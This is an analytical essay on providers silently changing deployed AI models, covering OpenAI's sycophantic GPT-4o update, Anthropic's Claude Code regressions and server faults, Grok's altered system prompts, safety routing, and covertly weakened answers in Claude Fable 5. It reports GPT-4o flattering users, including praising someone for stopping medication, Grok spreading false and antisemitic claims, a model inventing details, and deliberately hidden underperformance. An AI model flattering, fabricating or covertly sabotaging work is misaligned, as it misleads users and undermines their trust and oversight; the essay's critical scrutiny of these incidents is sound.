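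OpenAI's safety tests could stop a launch, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help, rather than harm to vulnerable users, such as a person who has stopped taking their medication. The company also tested answers to questions about suicide and health, but did not explain why those tests missed the kind of reply that users soon reported. It tracked hallucination (making things up) and deception mainly to follow its overall progress. It used red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, for frontier models and risky new products.

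In the A/B test, OpenAI gave different versions to small groups of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. The same kind of evidence had skewed the training. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up during training, they will probably do so in the test too, and the fault will look like an improvement.

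A company also learns little about small groups of users from a small test. In autumn 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the share was the same in April, that would be about 350,000 of the 500 million weekly users. OpenAI has not said how large its test was, but a test with 10,000 participants would have included only about seven such users. Even if HH had been terrible for all seven, the average result would barely have changed.

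OpenAI has experts try out each new version in what it calls "vibe checks", and some of them reported that HH felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged", and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. The team thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never reached the formal test reports, but in that case OpenAI had identified the problem before launch and failed to tell the people deciding whether to launch HH.

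OpenAI wrote that it "decided to launch" the update because of positive signals from users, and that this was "the wrong call". It did not say who overruled the testers. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not say who made the final decision. In July 2025, Georgetown Law still listed who had authorised the release as an open question.

Georgetown Law also links the launch to departures from OpenAI's safety teams and to reports that the company had cut safety testing time. Those cuts may help explain why the sycophancy test was not ready, but they do not explain why OpenAI launched the update after the remaining testers had noticed a problem.

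### How silent was the update?

OpenAI gave some notice of the update. On 25 April Altman posted that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". In a *Model Release Notes* entry with the same date, OpenAI told users that GPT-4o would be better at choosing when to save memories and at solving science and maths problems. It also mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds" that would make the model more proactive. By the next day Altman had admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery, and promised a fix, but he evidently didn't yet consider the flattery a reason to withdraw the update.

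A user who read all of this would have learned that something had changed and expected a better assistant. They would not have learned that OpenAI had altered what it rewarded in training, or that its own testers had doubts. In that sense the change was silent even though it came with an announcement. OpenAI later admitted that it had expected "a fairly subtle update" and so had not announced it proactively, and that the release notes had contained too little information. (An aviation process would have required it to classify the change as major or minor before approval.)

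Vague notices were normal for GPT-4o. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, all under the same name. It announced the August 2024 update as "Bug fixes and performance improvements" and explained that measuring and describing changes in a model's behaviour was still a research problem. That was a fair point, but the company's testers had described HH's main fault without first solving that problem.

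Developers using the API probably didn't get the update. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported on the day of the update that it was available only in ChatGPT. But The Decoder wrote that the alias chatgpt-4o-latest continued to point to the newest ChatGPT model, which would mean that some developers got HH too. The March update supports Neowin's account. OpenAI announced separately then that it had updated the alias, as Willison (2025) noted at the time, and the March release notes also mention the API, while the April entry doesn't. Nothing suggests that any dated GPT-4o snapshot changed, so the shop with the kettle would have been unaffected if it had pinned one.

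### Which promises did OpenAI keep?

OpenAI promised many reforms in its two explanations. The table compares the most specific promises with what OpenAI did afterwards, based mainly on the August 2026 copy of its *Model Release Notes*.

| Promise | What followed |
|---|---|
| Let users choose among default personalities | Kept: by late 2025 the options included "candid", "quirky" and "friendly" |
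| Announce updates proactively, even subtle ones | Partly kept: many small updates have entries, but some changes had none when they took effect |
| Explain the known limitations of incremental updates | Mostly not kept: a voice update in June 2025 has such a list, and later updates to text models do not |
| Offer an opt-in "alpha" test before some launches | No entry mentions one |
| Treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch | Hard to check, since a blocked launch leaves no entry |
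| Add sycophancy tests to the launch process | Hard to check here, since release notes do not include test scores |

After the April update, OpenAI became more open about small changes. In May 2025 it announced an edit to GPT-4o's instructions for generating images, and in January 2026 it announced a new personality prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant. It probably wouldn't have mentioned either a year earlier. But most of its update announcements describe only improvements. Incremental updates don't normally come with a system card, the safety report that OpenAI publishes for big launches, so users have little other information about what changed.

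OpenAI broke its promise of proactive notice within about five weeks. On 6 June 2025 it announced that it was rolling back a new version of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, deployed less than a week earlier, because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. To its credit, the company caught this fault without waiting for a public outcry. But the release notes contain no entry for the deployment, and users learned about the change only when OpenAI reversed it.

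On 10 January 2026 OpenAI reduced the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking at its Standard and Light settings, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also accidentally reduced the Extended setting, which people choose for difficult questions, and restored it 25 days later, on 4 February. The release notes describe the changes and the fix in an entry dated that day.

The most important reform, letting behaviour problems block a launch, is also the hardest for outsiders to check. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that expert testers should have a veto, so that anyone who wanted to launch over their objections would first have to persuade them. OpenAI promised only to give their judgement more weight, so managers can still overrule them. Mowshowitz also noted that the company never promised to stop using ratings as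 a reward. It said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is better than rewarding a quick thumbs-up, but flattery may also keep users satisfied in the long term.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, as less validating and more willing to push back against delusional thinking. A team from Stanford and Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

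The commercial pressure remained. In October 2025 Turley told employees that the safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, says the company looks at whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful to them. It often does, but people had also returned more often to HH. In March 2026, less than two weeks after releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI had to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…" in its replies. That is a small fault compared with praising someone for stopping their medication, but it resembles the Model Behavior team's complaint that HH was too eager to prolong conversations.

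### Was the quick rollback a success?

Lambert makes the best case for OpenAI. He thinks the company handled the response very well, and he rejects the suspicion that it made the model flattering on purpose. He argues that it had to choose between many good scores and vague misgivings among a few testers, and that researchers are trained to trust what they can measure. He also suggests that HH may have been a better assistant for most tasks and failed only at personal reflection and debate. OpenAI adds that no set of tests can catch everything, so some problems will appear only in real use. On this view, a company should release updates, watch closely and reverse its mistakes quickly, as OpenAI did.

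Mowshowitz considers the process close to a "five alarm fire" because OpenAI had not tested for an obvious fault and then ignored the experts who noticed it. John Pressman, whom he quotes, thinks outsiders know too little to tell a simple deployment mistake from something much worse. That caution makes sense for the training, since OpenAI published few details about it. It is less convincing for the launch decision, because OpenAI's account shows that it had a warning and released the update to everyone within two days.

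OpenAI rolled the update back quickly, and many companies would have taken longer to admit the mistake. But the rollback depended on users who recognised the flattery and complained. The people at greatest risk were the least likely to complain, since someone who believes ChatGPT's claim that he is a messenger from God has no reason to report a fault. Public complaints also work best against obvious flattery. GG was subtler, and OpenAI kept it as the default for about four weeks before HH and brought it back afterwards.

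Users therefore did serve as the test for HH, and OpenAI could have used far fewer of them. The update fixed no urgent problem, so the company could have limited it to a small group while it investigated what the testers disliked. Everyone else would have waited some days or weeks longer for better maths and memory. Instead, hundreds of millions of people got the new version, and OpenAI announced the correction in blog posts and release notes. A person whom ChatGPT had praised on Saturday for giving up their medication would have had to find one of those posts to learn that OpenAI no longer stood by the model that wrote the reply. Georgetown Law asked how OpenAI had informed such users, and the company described no attempt to contact them in its public explanations.

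## How can a model get worse when its weights stay the same?

In the GPT-4o update, OpenAI changed the model's weights but kept its name. A provider can also make a model worse by changing only the software or the instructions around it. Anthropic did this by accident on its servers in 2025 and in Claude Code in 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had three public failures in 2025 with the instructions for its chatbot, Grok.

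### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is a program that lets a model read files, edit them and run commands to carry out programming tasks. From early March 2026, many users complained that it had become careless and forgetful. On 23 April, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes it had made to Claude Code and said the API had worked normally throughout.

| Change | In effect | Models affected | Notice at the time |
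|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | A message in the program and a changelog entry |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | None in the changelog |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 | None in the changelog |

Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse answers on most tasks but was much faster. The weights stayed the same, but the model spent less time thinking.

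A small drop in average performance can hide a large drop on difficult tasks. Suppose medium effort makes no difference on 90 of 100 tasks but cuts the success rate on the 10 hardest from 80% to 50%. The average success rate would fall by only three percentage points, but a developer who uses Claude Code mostly for hard problems would see it fail on half of them instead of a fifth.

The caching bug needs some background. Claude Code sends the model's earlier reasoning back at every turn so that the model can take account of why it made each edit. Processing the whole conversation afresh each time would be slow and expensive, so Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy in a temporary store called a cache. If the user stops working for a while, the servers delete the copy to make room for other people's. When the user returns and sends a message, the servers have to process everything again,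 which uses up part of the user's allowance. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) cites an extreme case from Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, in which the conversation had reached 900,000 tokens.

On 26 March Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume a Claude Code session after an hour's break. Claude Code was supposed to drop the old reasoning once, resume with a shorter conversation and then keep all new reasoning as usual. Instead, every request for the rest of the session included an instruction to the API to keep only the most recent block of reasoning.

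Suppose the shop's developer comes back from a long lunch and asks Claude Code to tidy up the returns program. The model reasons that it must keep an odd-looking function because the invoicing program uses it. Two messages later, the model can still see in the conversation that it left the function alone, but not why, so it may delete it. Sending a message while the model was using a tool made the problem worse, because Claude Code treated the message as a new turn and discarded the reasoning behind the step in progress.

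The bug also kept the cache from helping. A cache helps only when a new request starts with the same text as the previous one, and the repeated deletions kept changing that text. Anthropic believes this is why some users used up their allowances unusually fast.

The third change was a line added to Claude Code's system prompt when Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April. Because Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, the line limited it to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing. During its investigation, it ran a wider set of tests, removing lines of the prompt to measure the effect of each, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

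Anthropic did not name the test or explain the drop. A model builds on the text it has already written, so shorter notes between steps may have given it less to work from. Users of Opus 4.7 were unlikely to notice the problem because the new model and the limit arrived on the same day.

### What users knew

Anthropic disclosed the longest-lasting change, a lower default effort, so LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) is wrong about that change when it accuses the company of having "silently degraded" Claude Code for seven weeks. Besides showing a message in the program, Anthropic announced in Claude Code's changelog on 4 March that Opus 4.6 would default to medium effort for Max and Team subscribers, and explained how to change it. Anthropic later added startup notices and a menu for choosing the effort, but most users stayed on medium.

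People do miss such notices. One developer told Cherny that they had learned of the new default only after the quality "nosedived", and that they had lost perhaps a day's work. Cherny wrote that Anthropic tries not to change settings on users' behalf and would ideally have launched the model at medium effort. Users would then have seen no drop in quality, although the model would have done no better on hard tasks.

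LeadDev's accusation fits the other two changes. The changelog for version 2.1.84, released on 26 March, lists dozens of small changes, including a new way of displaying token counts above a million, but not the deletion of old reasoning. The entries for 10 and 16 April don't mention the bug fix or the length limit either. A commenter quoted by InfoQ objected that Anthropic publishes benchmark scores obtained with one system prompt and then changes the prompt without telling anyone.

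### The dispute over the evidence

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. In early April she argued on GitHub that Claude Code had been getting worse since February and that it "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks" (TechRadar, 2026). Her analysis covered 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) published the same figures and said that they came from his own logs and that Claude had written the analysis.

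The main finding was that the model was reading much less code before changing it. Between 30 January and 12 February it read 6.6 files for every edit, and between 8 and 23 March it read 2.0. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. The user also interrupted to correct it more than six times as often.

These differences are large, and InfoQ judged that the symptoms closely matched Anthropic's three causes, but the dates match less well. The ratio of reads to edits had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the effort. According to Cherny, Opus 4.6 arrived in Claude Code around 9 February with a new default, adaptive thinking, in which the model determines how long it reasons. Most of benvanik's "good" period came before that, so he may have been partly comparing two models.

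His work had changed as well. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time, and by early March he was running five to ten or more across ten projects. His percentages imply about 1,200 edits in the good period and 15,000 in the bad one. His script for catching the model when it tried to stop early or avoid responsibility went off 173 times between 8 and 25 March and never before. But he wrote the script in response to that behaviour, so the earlier zero may only mean that the script did not exist yet. The analysis is good evidence that Claude Code served this user much worse in March, but it does little to establish why.

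Cherny replied on 6 April in the Hacker News thread *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*. He said that Claude Code had begun to hide the model's reasoning from users. This changed only the display, he said, but anyone working from saved transcripts might mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. That was a fair warning about the March data, but it could not explain the fall in February, when the reasoning was still visible and benvanik estimated that its typical length had dropped by 67%. For that period Cherny pointed to adaptive thinking. He also mentioned the lower default effort and explained how to raise it.

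He did not mention the caching bug, which had by then been deleting reasoning from people's sessions for 11 days. Anthropic fixed it four days later and says that finding the cause took more than a week, so it was probably still looking when he replied. But his answer did not explain the real forgetfulness that users had noticed, and some told Fortune (2026) that they felt "gaslit".

Many suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. On 16 April, in Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), the company denied that the lower effort had anything to do with a shortage of computing capacity or with the needs of Mythos, its most powerful model at the time. There is no evidence that it degraded Claude Code on purpose, and the caching bug made requests more expensive to serve. Still, Anthropic later said that medium effort also helped users get the most from their usage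 limits, and it would hardly need such limits if computing power were plentiful.

A model's benchmark score can fall because the test has changed. BridgeMind, which runs the BridgeBench benchmark, announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from second to tenth place in its hallucination test, with accuracy down from 83.3% to 68.3%. Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 'Nerfed' Criticized* reports that the computer scientist Paul Calcraft replied that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks in both tests, the model's results had barely changed.

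Calcraft called BridgeMind's claim "incredibly bad science", according to BeInCrypto, and he was right. If an unchanged model scores 83.3% on the original six tasks and 64.6% on the 24 new ones, its overall score is 68.3%, so BridgeMind could have got its result just by adding harder questions. And if it sent its questions through the API, it could not have detected the faults in Claude Code. Many of the people who believed the claim were still right that their tool had got worse.

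### Faults on Anthropic's servers

The API itself had failed the previous summer. Anthropic's postmortem describes three faults that overlapped in August and early September 2025.

On 5 August, Anthropic's routing began to send some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for inputs of up to a million tokens. Those servers gave worse answers to short requests, and Anthropic did not explain why. At first the error affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made it far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The peak on Amazon's Bedrock was 0.18%.

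About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Even the early error rate could have reached that many people. If each request has a 0.8% chance of going astray, someone who sends 45 requests has a 30% chance of being affected at least once:

$$1-(1-0.008)^{45}\approx 0.30$$

The real pattern was less even, because the sticky routing kept some people on the wrong servers while others had no trouble at all.

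The second fault, a configuration error on Anthropic's TPU servers, began on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for eight.

The third fault was in the code that picks each token. A large model runs on many chips, each of which holds some of the probabilities, and the code has to find the highest ones across all of them. In December 2024 Anthropic discovered that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so different steps could rank different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in late August 2025 when they deployed new code that they thought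 had fixed the problem. The workaround had also been hiding a separate bug, in which a fast method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones, depending on the batch size and the model's configuration.

Suppose the shop's model is completing the sentence "You can return the kettle within … days". It gives "30" a probability of 90%, "14" a probability of 6% and "60" a probability of 4%. If the code drops "30", it picks one of the other two, and the customer gets the wrong policy even though the model's weights favored the right one. The next customer may get the correct answer, because the bug depends on the batch size, which changes with traffic. The bug could also appear or disappear when engineers turned on their debugging tools.

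Anthropic confirmed this fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the code for that model on 4 September. It also rolled back the code for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users' reports suggested the same problem, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution. It then switched to a slightly slower but exact method of finding the top candidates. The company did not say what share of traffic the second and third faults affected, so outsiders can't tell which of the three did the most harm.

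The routing fault lasted 30 days before Anthropic deployed a fix. Users began complaining in early August, but the company did not start investigating until late that month. On 9 September, its status notices, *Model output quality* (2025), described the fault as resolved, although the fix took another week to reach all of Anthropic's own platform.

### Grok's instructions

The system prompt is the easiest layer around a model to change and perhaps the easiest to misuse. In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had made the change without asking, and removed the instruction.

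On 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that for several hours the bot made false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to unrelated questions. xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that the person responsible had bypassed its review process. Neowin (2025) noted that xAI did not identify the person. Grok also cast doubt on the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same change caused this.

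According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI went beyond a correction this time and promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch for bad replies around the clock.

The third incident came less than two months later. In early July xAI added an instruction telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them well. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler, and xAI deleted the line. In its apology, however, the company mainly blamed an update to the software around the bot. It said the update had brought old instructions back into use for about 16 hours, including one to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering, and that this had led Grok to copy the views of extremists. xAI said the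 underlying model was not at fault, and it removed the old code and reorganised the system.

The May reforms helped a little, because xAI now published the prompt and outsiders could read the line about political correctness. But the stricter review could only stop employees from acting alone, and it would not catch a bad instruction unless the reviewers recognised it as bad. xAI did not describe either of the July changes as unauthorised.

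### Why the companies noticed so late

To Anthropic, both sets of faults looked like ordinary complaints. In spring 2026, a developer who had set the effort to high and worked in short sessions would have noticed nothing before 16 April. A colleague who kept the default and left sessions open overnight could have had two problems at once from 26 March to 7 April. If they had compared notes, the colleague would have seemed to be imagining the problems. In 2025, Anthropic saw complaints jump on 29 August but did not connect them with that day's change to its traffic, because such changes were routine.

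The company's tests missed the server faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A programming test that checks the finished code gives full marks to a model that made a mistake and then corrected it, even though a person watching it work would see the mistake. Privacy rules also stopped engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong.

After those faults, Anthropic promised to test quality continuously on its live servers. Those tests should catch another routing error, but they probably would not have caught any of the changes in Claude Code, because the servers correctly handled the requests the program sent.

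Many Anthropic employees use Claude Code every day, but often in versions built to test new features. An internal-only experiment made the caching bug harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change to the display of reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tried the public version. The bug also got past human and automated code reviews. Anthropic calls sessions left idle for an hour a corner case, but Willison had 11 open when he read the company's account, and he estimates that he spends more time in them than in new sessions.

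Anthropic has since promised to have more employees use the public version and to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Changes that might make the model less capable will get a longer trial and reach users gradually. Anthropic also plans to give its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code, because Opus 4.7 found the caching bug when given that code, while Opus 4.6 did not. This result is encouraging, but the engineers already knew that the change contained a bug, and they did not report how many false alarms the reviewer raises on sound code.

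Users supplied much of the decisive evidence. Anthropic credits people who sent feedback from inside Claude Code or posted examples that its engineers could reproduce, and it had also thanked users for detailed reports in 2025. Users also discovered Grok's fixation on South Africa. User reports work best when a person reads the model's output, and nobody does that at the shop's returns desk.

Almost everything known about the causes comes from the companies that made the mistakes. No outsider has inspected Anthropic's servers to confirm that 16% of requests were misrouted, or seen who edited Grok's prompt. The little that outsiders can check suggests that even a frank account may be incomplete. Anthropic says it reversed the reduction in effort on 7 April, but the changelog for that day lists a return to the high setting only for customers using API keys or cloud services and for the Team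 and Enterprise plans. It doesn't list Max subscribers, whom Anthropic had moved to medium in March, and neither does any later entry up to 18 April.

Cherny also found signs of a cause that Anthropic's report doesn't mention. He read five transcripts from a user who was already on high effort. The model had invented details, such as a version number and a list of software packages, on exactly the turns where adaptive thinking had given it no reasoning. Its answers were correct on the turns where it had reasoned at length. He suggested turning adaptive thinking off while his colleagues investigated.

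## When do providers deliberately give users a different or weaker model?

Anthropic made Claude Code forgetful by accident, but providers also switch models on purpose. Besides redirecting retired model names, they send easy questions to cheaper models and sensitive ones to models they consider safer. In June 2026, Anthropic released a model that could give certain users weaker answers without telling them.

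### Routing to save time and money

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the name covered several models in ChatGPT. VentureBeat counted four variants, with an optional "thinking" mode for harder tasks. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) explains that a router chose between "efficient chat models" and reasoning models according to the context of the conversation. Someone who asked for a synonym got a quick answer, and OpenAI didn't use computing power on reasoning that would not have improved it.

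Part of the router failed on launch day. Altman wrote the next day that the "autoswitcher" had been out of commission "for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). According to *The GPT-5 rollout has been a big mess*, the router kept choosing less capable variants unless users added phrases such as "think harder". Many people who tried GPT-5 that day therefore judged a weaker variant. Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering and easier to turn on thinking manually.

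He also said that OpenAI was adjusting the "decision boundary", the line between messages that get a quick reply and messages that get reasoning. OpenAI can repair an outage, but it can also move this line whenever it likes. Suppose a reply with reasoning costs ten times as much as a quick one, and the router sends 20% of messages to the reasoning model. The average cost per message, counted in quick replies, is

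$$0.8\times 1+0.2\times 10=2.8$$

If OpenAI changes the threshold so that only 15% of messages get reasoning, the average falls to 2.35 and the company saves 16%. A quarter of the messages that used to get reasoning now get a quick reply, although none of the models behind the name have changed. These figures are invented, and OpenAI could equally change the threshold so that more messages get reasoning. Altman said the August adjustment would help people get the right model more often. But a change that saves the provider money could also give users more wrong answers, so it would help them to know when the threshold changes.

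### Routing sensitive conversations

Paying users could avoid the router by choosing a model themselves, and some went back to GPT-4o. On 2 September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would soon move some conversations, such as those in which its system detected signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, "regardless of which model a person first selected". In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models followed its safety guidelines more consistently and better resisted attempts to get around them.

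There was a good case for this, because GPT-4o had reinforced some users' delusions that year, and a person in that state is unlikely to choose a more sceptical model themselves. Following guidelines is a reasonable place to start, though a model can follow them without helping someone in distress.

When OpenAI began testing the system later that month, it used a broader trigger. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September, Nick Turley wrote that ChatGPT might switch models mid-chat when the conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The switch applied to one message at a time. The Decoder noted that this trigger went far beyond the "acute distress" of the original announcement. It also reported that users had identified a model called "gpt-5-chat-safety" among those answering them.

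Turley said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, but they would have to suspect a switch before they thought to ask. And because OpenAI routed each message separately, the default model might answer the question "Which model are you?" even if a different model had written the previous reply. Turley did not explain whether ChatGPT would name the model that wrote the reply that had made the user suspicious.

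Subscribers were angry, especially those who had paid to keep GPT-4o. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that they could not turn the routing off, and quotes one who called the model menu "basically UI theater". BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* reports that others accused OpenAI of treating adults like children.

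Even an accurate detector would have annoyed many people who were well. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users, or 700 in every million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else, it would flag 630 people who show signs and 9,993 who don't, so about 94% of the switches would be false alarms. A trigger that includes all emotional topics would also catch people writing sad stories.

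A false alarm does little harm if the user still gets a capable model and a slightly stiffer reply, and it may well be worth accepting for the sake of the 630. It is harder to see why OpenAI hid the switch. Perhaps it worried that a notice would upset someone in distress, but Turley didn't give that reason. A small label would have told the novelist why ChatGPT's tone had changed.

### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

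OpenAI's routers switched users to a different model. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that made the model less useful without switching users to another one.

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable 5 differs in having added safeguards. These include classifiers, which are separate systems that check for requests on risky subjects. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, for instance, the consumer apps have Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead and notify the user. In the API, the request fails by default, and the response includes a refusal category. If the shop with the kettle used Fable 5, its developer could choose to have Opus 4.8 answer blocked requests, and the response would record the substitution.

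Anthropic treated requests for help with frontier model development (building the most advanced language models) differently. These included requests about pretraining pipelines (the systems for a model's first large training run), infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. In the original card, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic wrote that the safeguards for these requests "will not be visible to the user" and would limit Fable's effectiveness through methods such as changing the prompt, steering vectors (which shift the model's internal activity as it runs) or light fine-tuning.

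| Subject of the request | At release, 9 June | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity; biology and chemistry | Visible fallback to Opus 4.8 | The same |
| Distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs) | Visible fallback to Opus 4.8 | The same |
| Frontier model development | Fable 5 answers less effectively, with no notice | Visible fallback to Opus 4.8 |

The original card listed distillation among the subjects with visible safeguards, although TechBriefly (2026) named it as the target of the hidden ones. In the same passage, Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic rewrote the card's section on safeguards on 11 June, and it no longer includes the estimate or the hidden safeguards.

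Only three requests in 10,000 were affected, but they were not spread evenly across customers. If the affected organisations made up 0.1% of customers and each sent an average number of requests, about 30% of their requests would have been affected. If they sent ten times the average, the share would have been 3%. Either rate could seriously disrupt a research project. These are rough calculations from Anthropic's own estimate, which no outsider could check. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* mentions confident claims on social media that the true rate must have been much higher, but users could hardly have measured a safeguard designed to go unnoticed.

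Anthropic said it restricted these requests because it worried about speeding up AI development, and especially about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, although it admitted that it was uncertain how severe these risks were. It also pointed out that its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, and that a technical safeguard would be effective against the people most willing to break those terms.

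### The objections

The passage was in a 319-page document, but researchers found it within hours. Goldman (2026) collected some of the responses in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling" and anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety talk is hype to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI, a nonprofit research group, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would increase its lead.

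Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, imagined Claude "becoming a bit dumb" when someone asked for help with AI for Alzheimer's disease. His example fell outside the policy, which covered the development of frontier language models, and according to the card, the vast majority of coding work would be unaffected. But a medical researcher training a large model might need much the same code as a rival lab. If a classifier mistook the researcher's work for frontier model development, the researcher would not have known.

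Lambert made a longer, more precise criticism in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He accepted the visible fallbacks for cybersecurity and biology as frustrating but consistent, and asked why Anthropic had not built one for AI research too. Because only the AI research safeguard was hidden, it looked to him like a way to protect Anthropic's market position. He wrote that he could no longer trust the best model in the world with his professional work.

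### Why hide a safeguard?

Anthropic answered Lambert's question when it abandoned the policy. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, it said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it to find out what it catches, so it has to be robust. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, which allowed Anthropic to release Fable 5 sooner and interfere with very few legitimate requests by mistake.

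Mowshowitz thinks this was the real reason. He says that, judged only by the model's output, the hidden version was the most user-friendly one that met Anthropic's requirements. Most people working on ordinary machine learning would have kept the full model, whereas a visible classifier has to cover a wider range of requests and sends some of these users to Opus 4.8. He also points out that every AI company already suppresses some outputs in ways users can't see, because training makes models avoid certain subjects.

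Anthropic's hidden safeguard may have been harder to detect than a weakness introduced in training. A model that has learned to avoid a subject does so for everyone, so testers can discover the weakness and warn others. The safeguard depended on the model's assessment of the task, or at least on what a classifier detected, so a tester with harmless questions might have seen Fable 5 at full strength.

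The harm would have been worst in research. Suppose a university team has an idea for training models with less computing power and asks Fable 5 to write the code for an experiment. A classifier flags the request, and Fable writes code that runs but trains the model badly. The team sees the poor results and publishes the conclusion that the idea doesn't work. The team would have written the code itself or used another model if Fable had refused, or would at least have known to check the code if Opus 4.8 had visibly taken over.

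The team also couldn't have appealed, because it wouldn't have known about the mistake. When people see a mistaken refusal, they can contest it, and their complaints help the provider correct the classifier. Hidden mistakes generate no such complaints, so even Anthropic would have had difficulty correcting its estimate that very few people were affected.

A hidden safeguard can also make users distrust answers it didn't affect. Models often make mistakes, and once a provider admits to causing a few on purpose, users have reason to suspect the rest. Mowshowitz supposes that 3% of queries might come from users who worry about hidden interference. In 100,000 queries, the safeguard would affect about 30, but 3,000 would come from users who wondered whether a poor answer was sabotage or an ordinary mistake. He would prefer a visible safeguard even if it triggered ten times as often, on 300 queries,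 because the worst outcome would be an answer from Opus 4.8. The 3% is a guess, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.

The methods could also have side effects. In the revised card, Anthropic disclosed that early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in Mythos 5, but said the released version did not increase the apparent distress. The card gives no measurements of how much worse the answers became.

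### What Anthropic conceded, and what visibility costs

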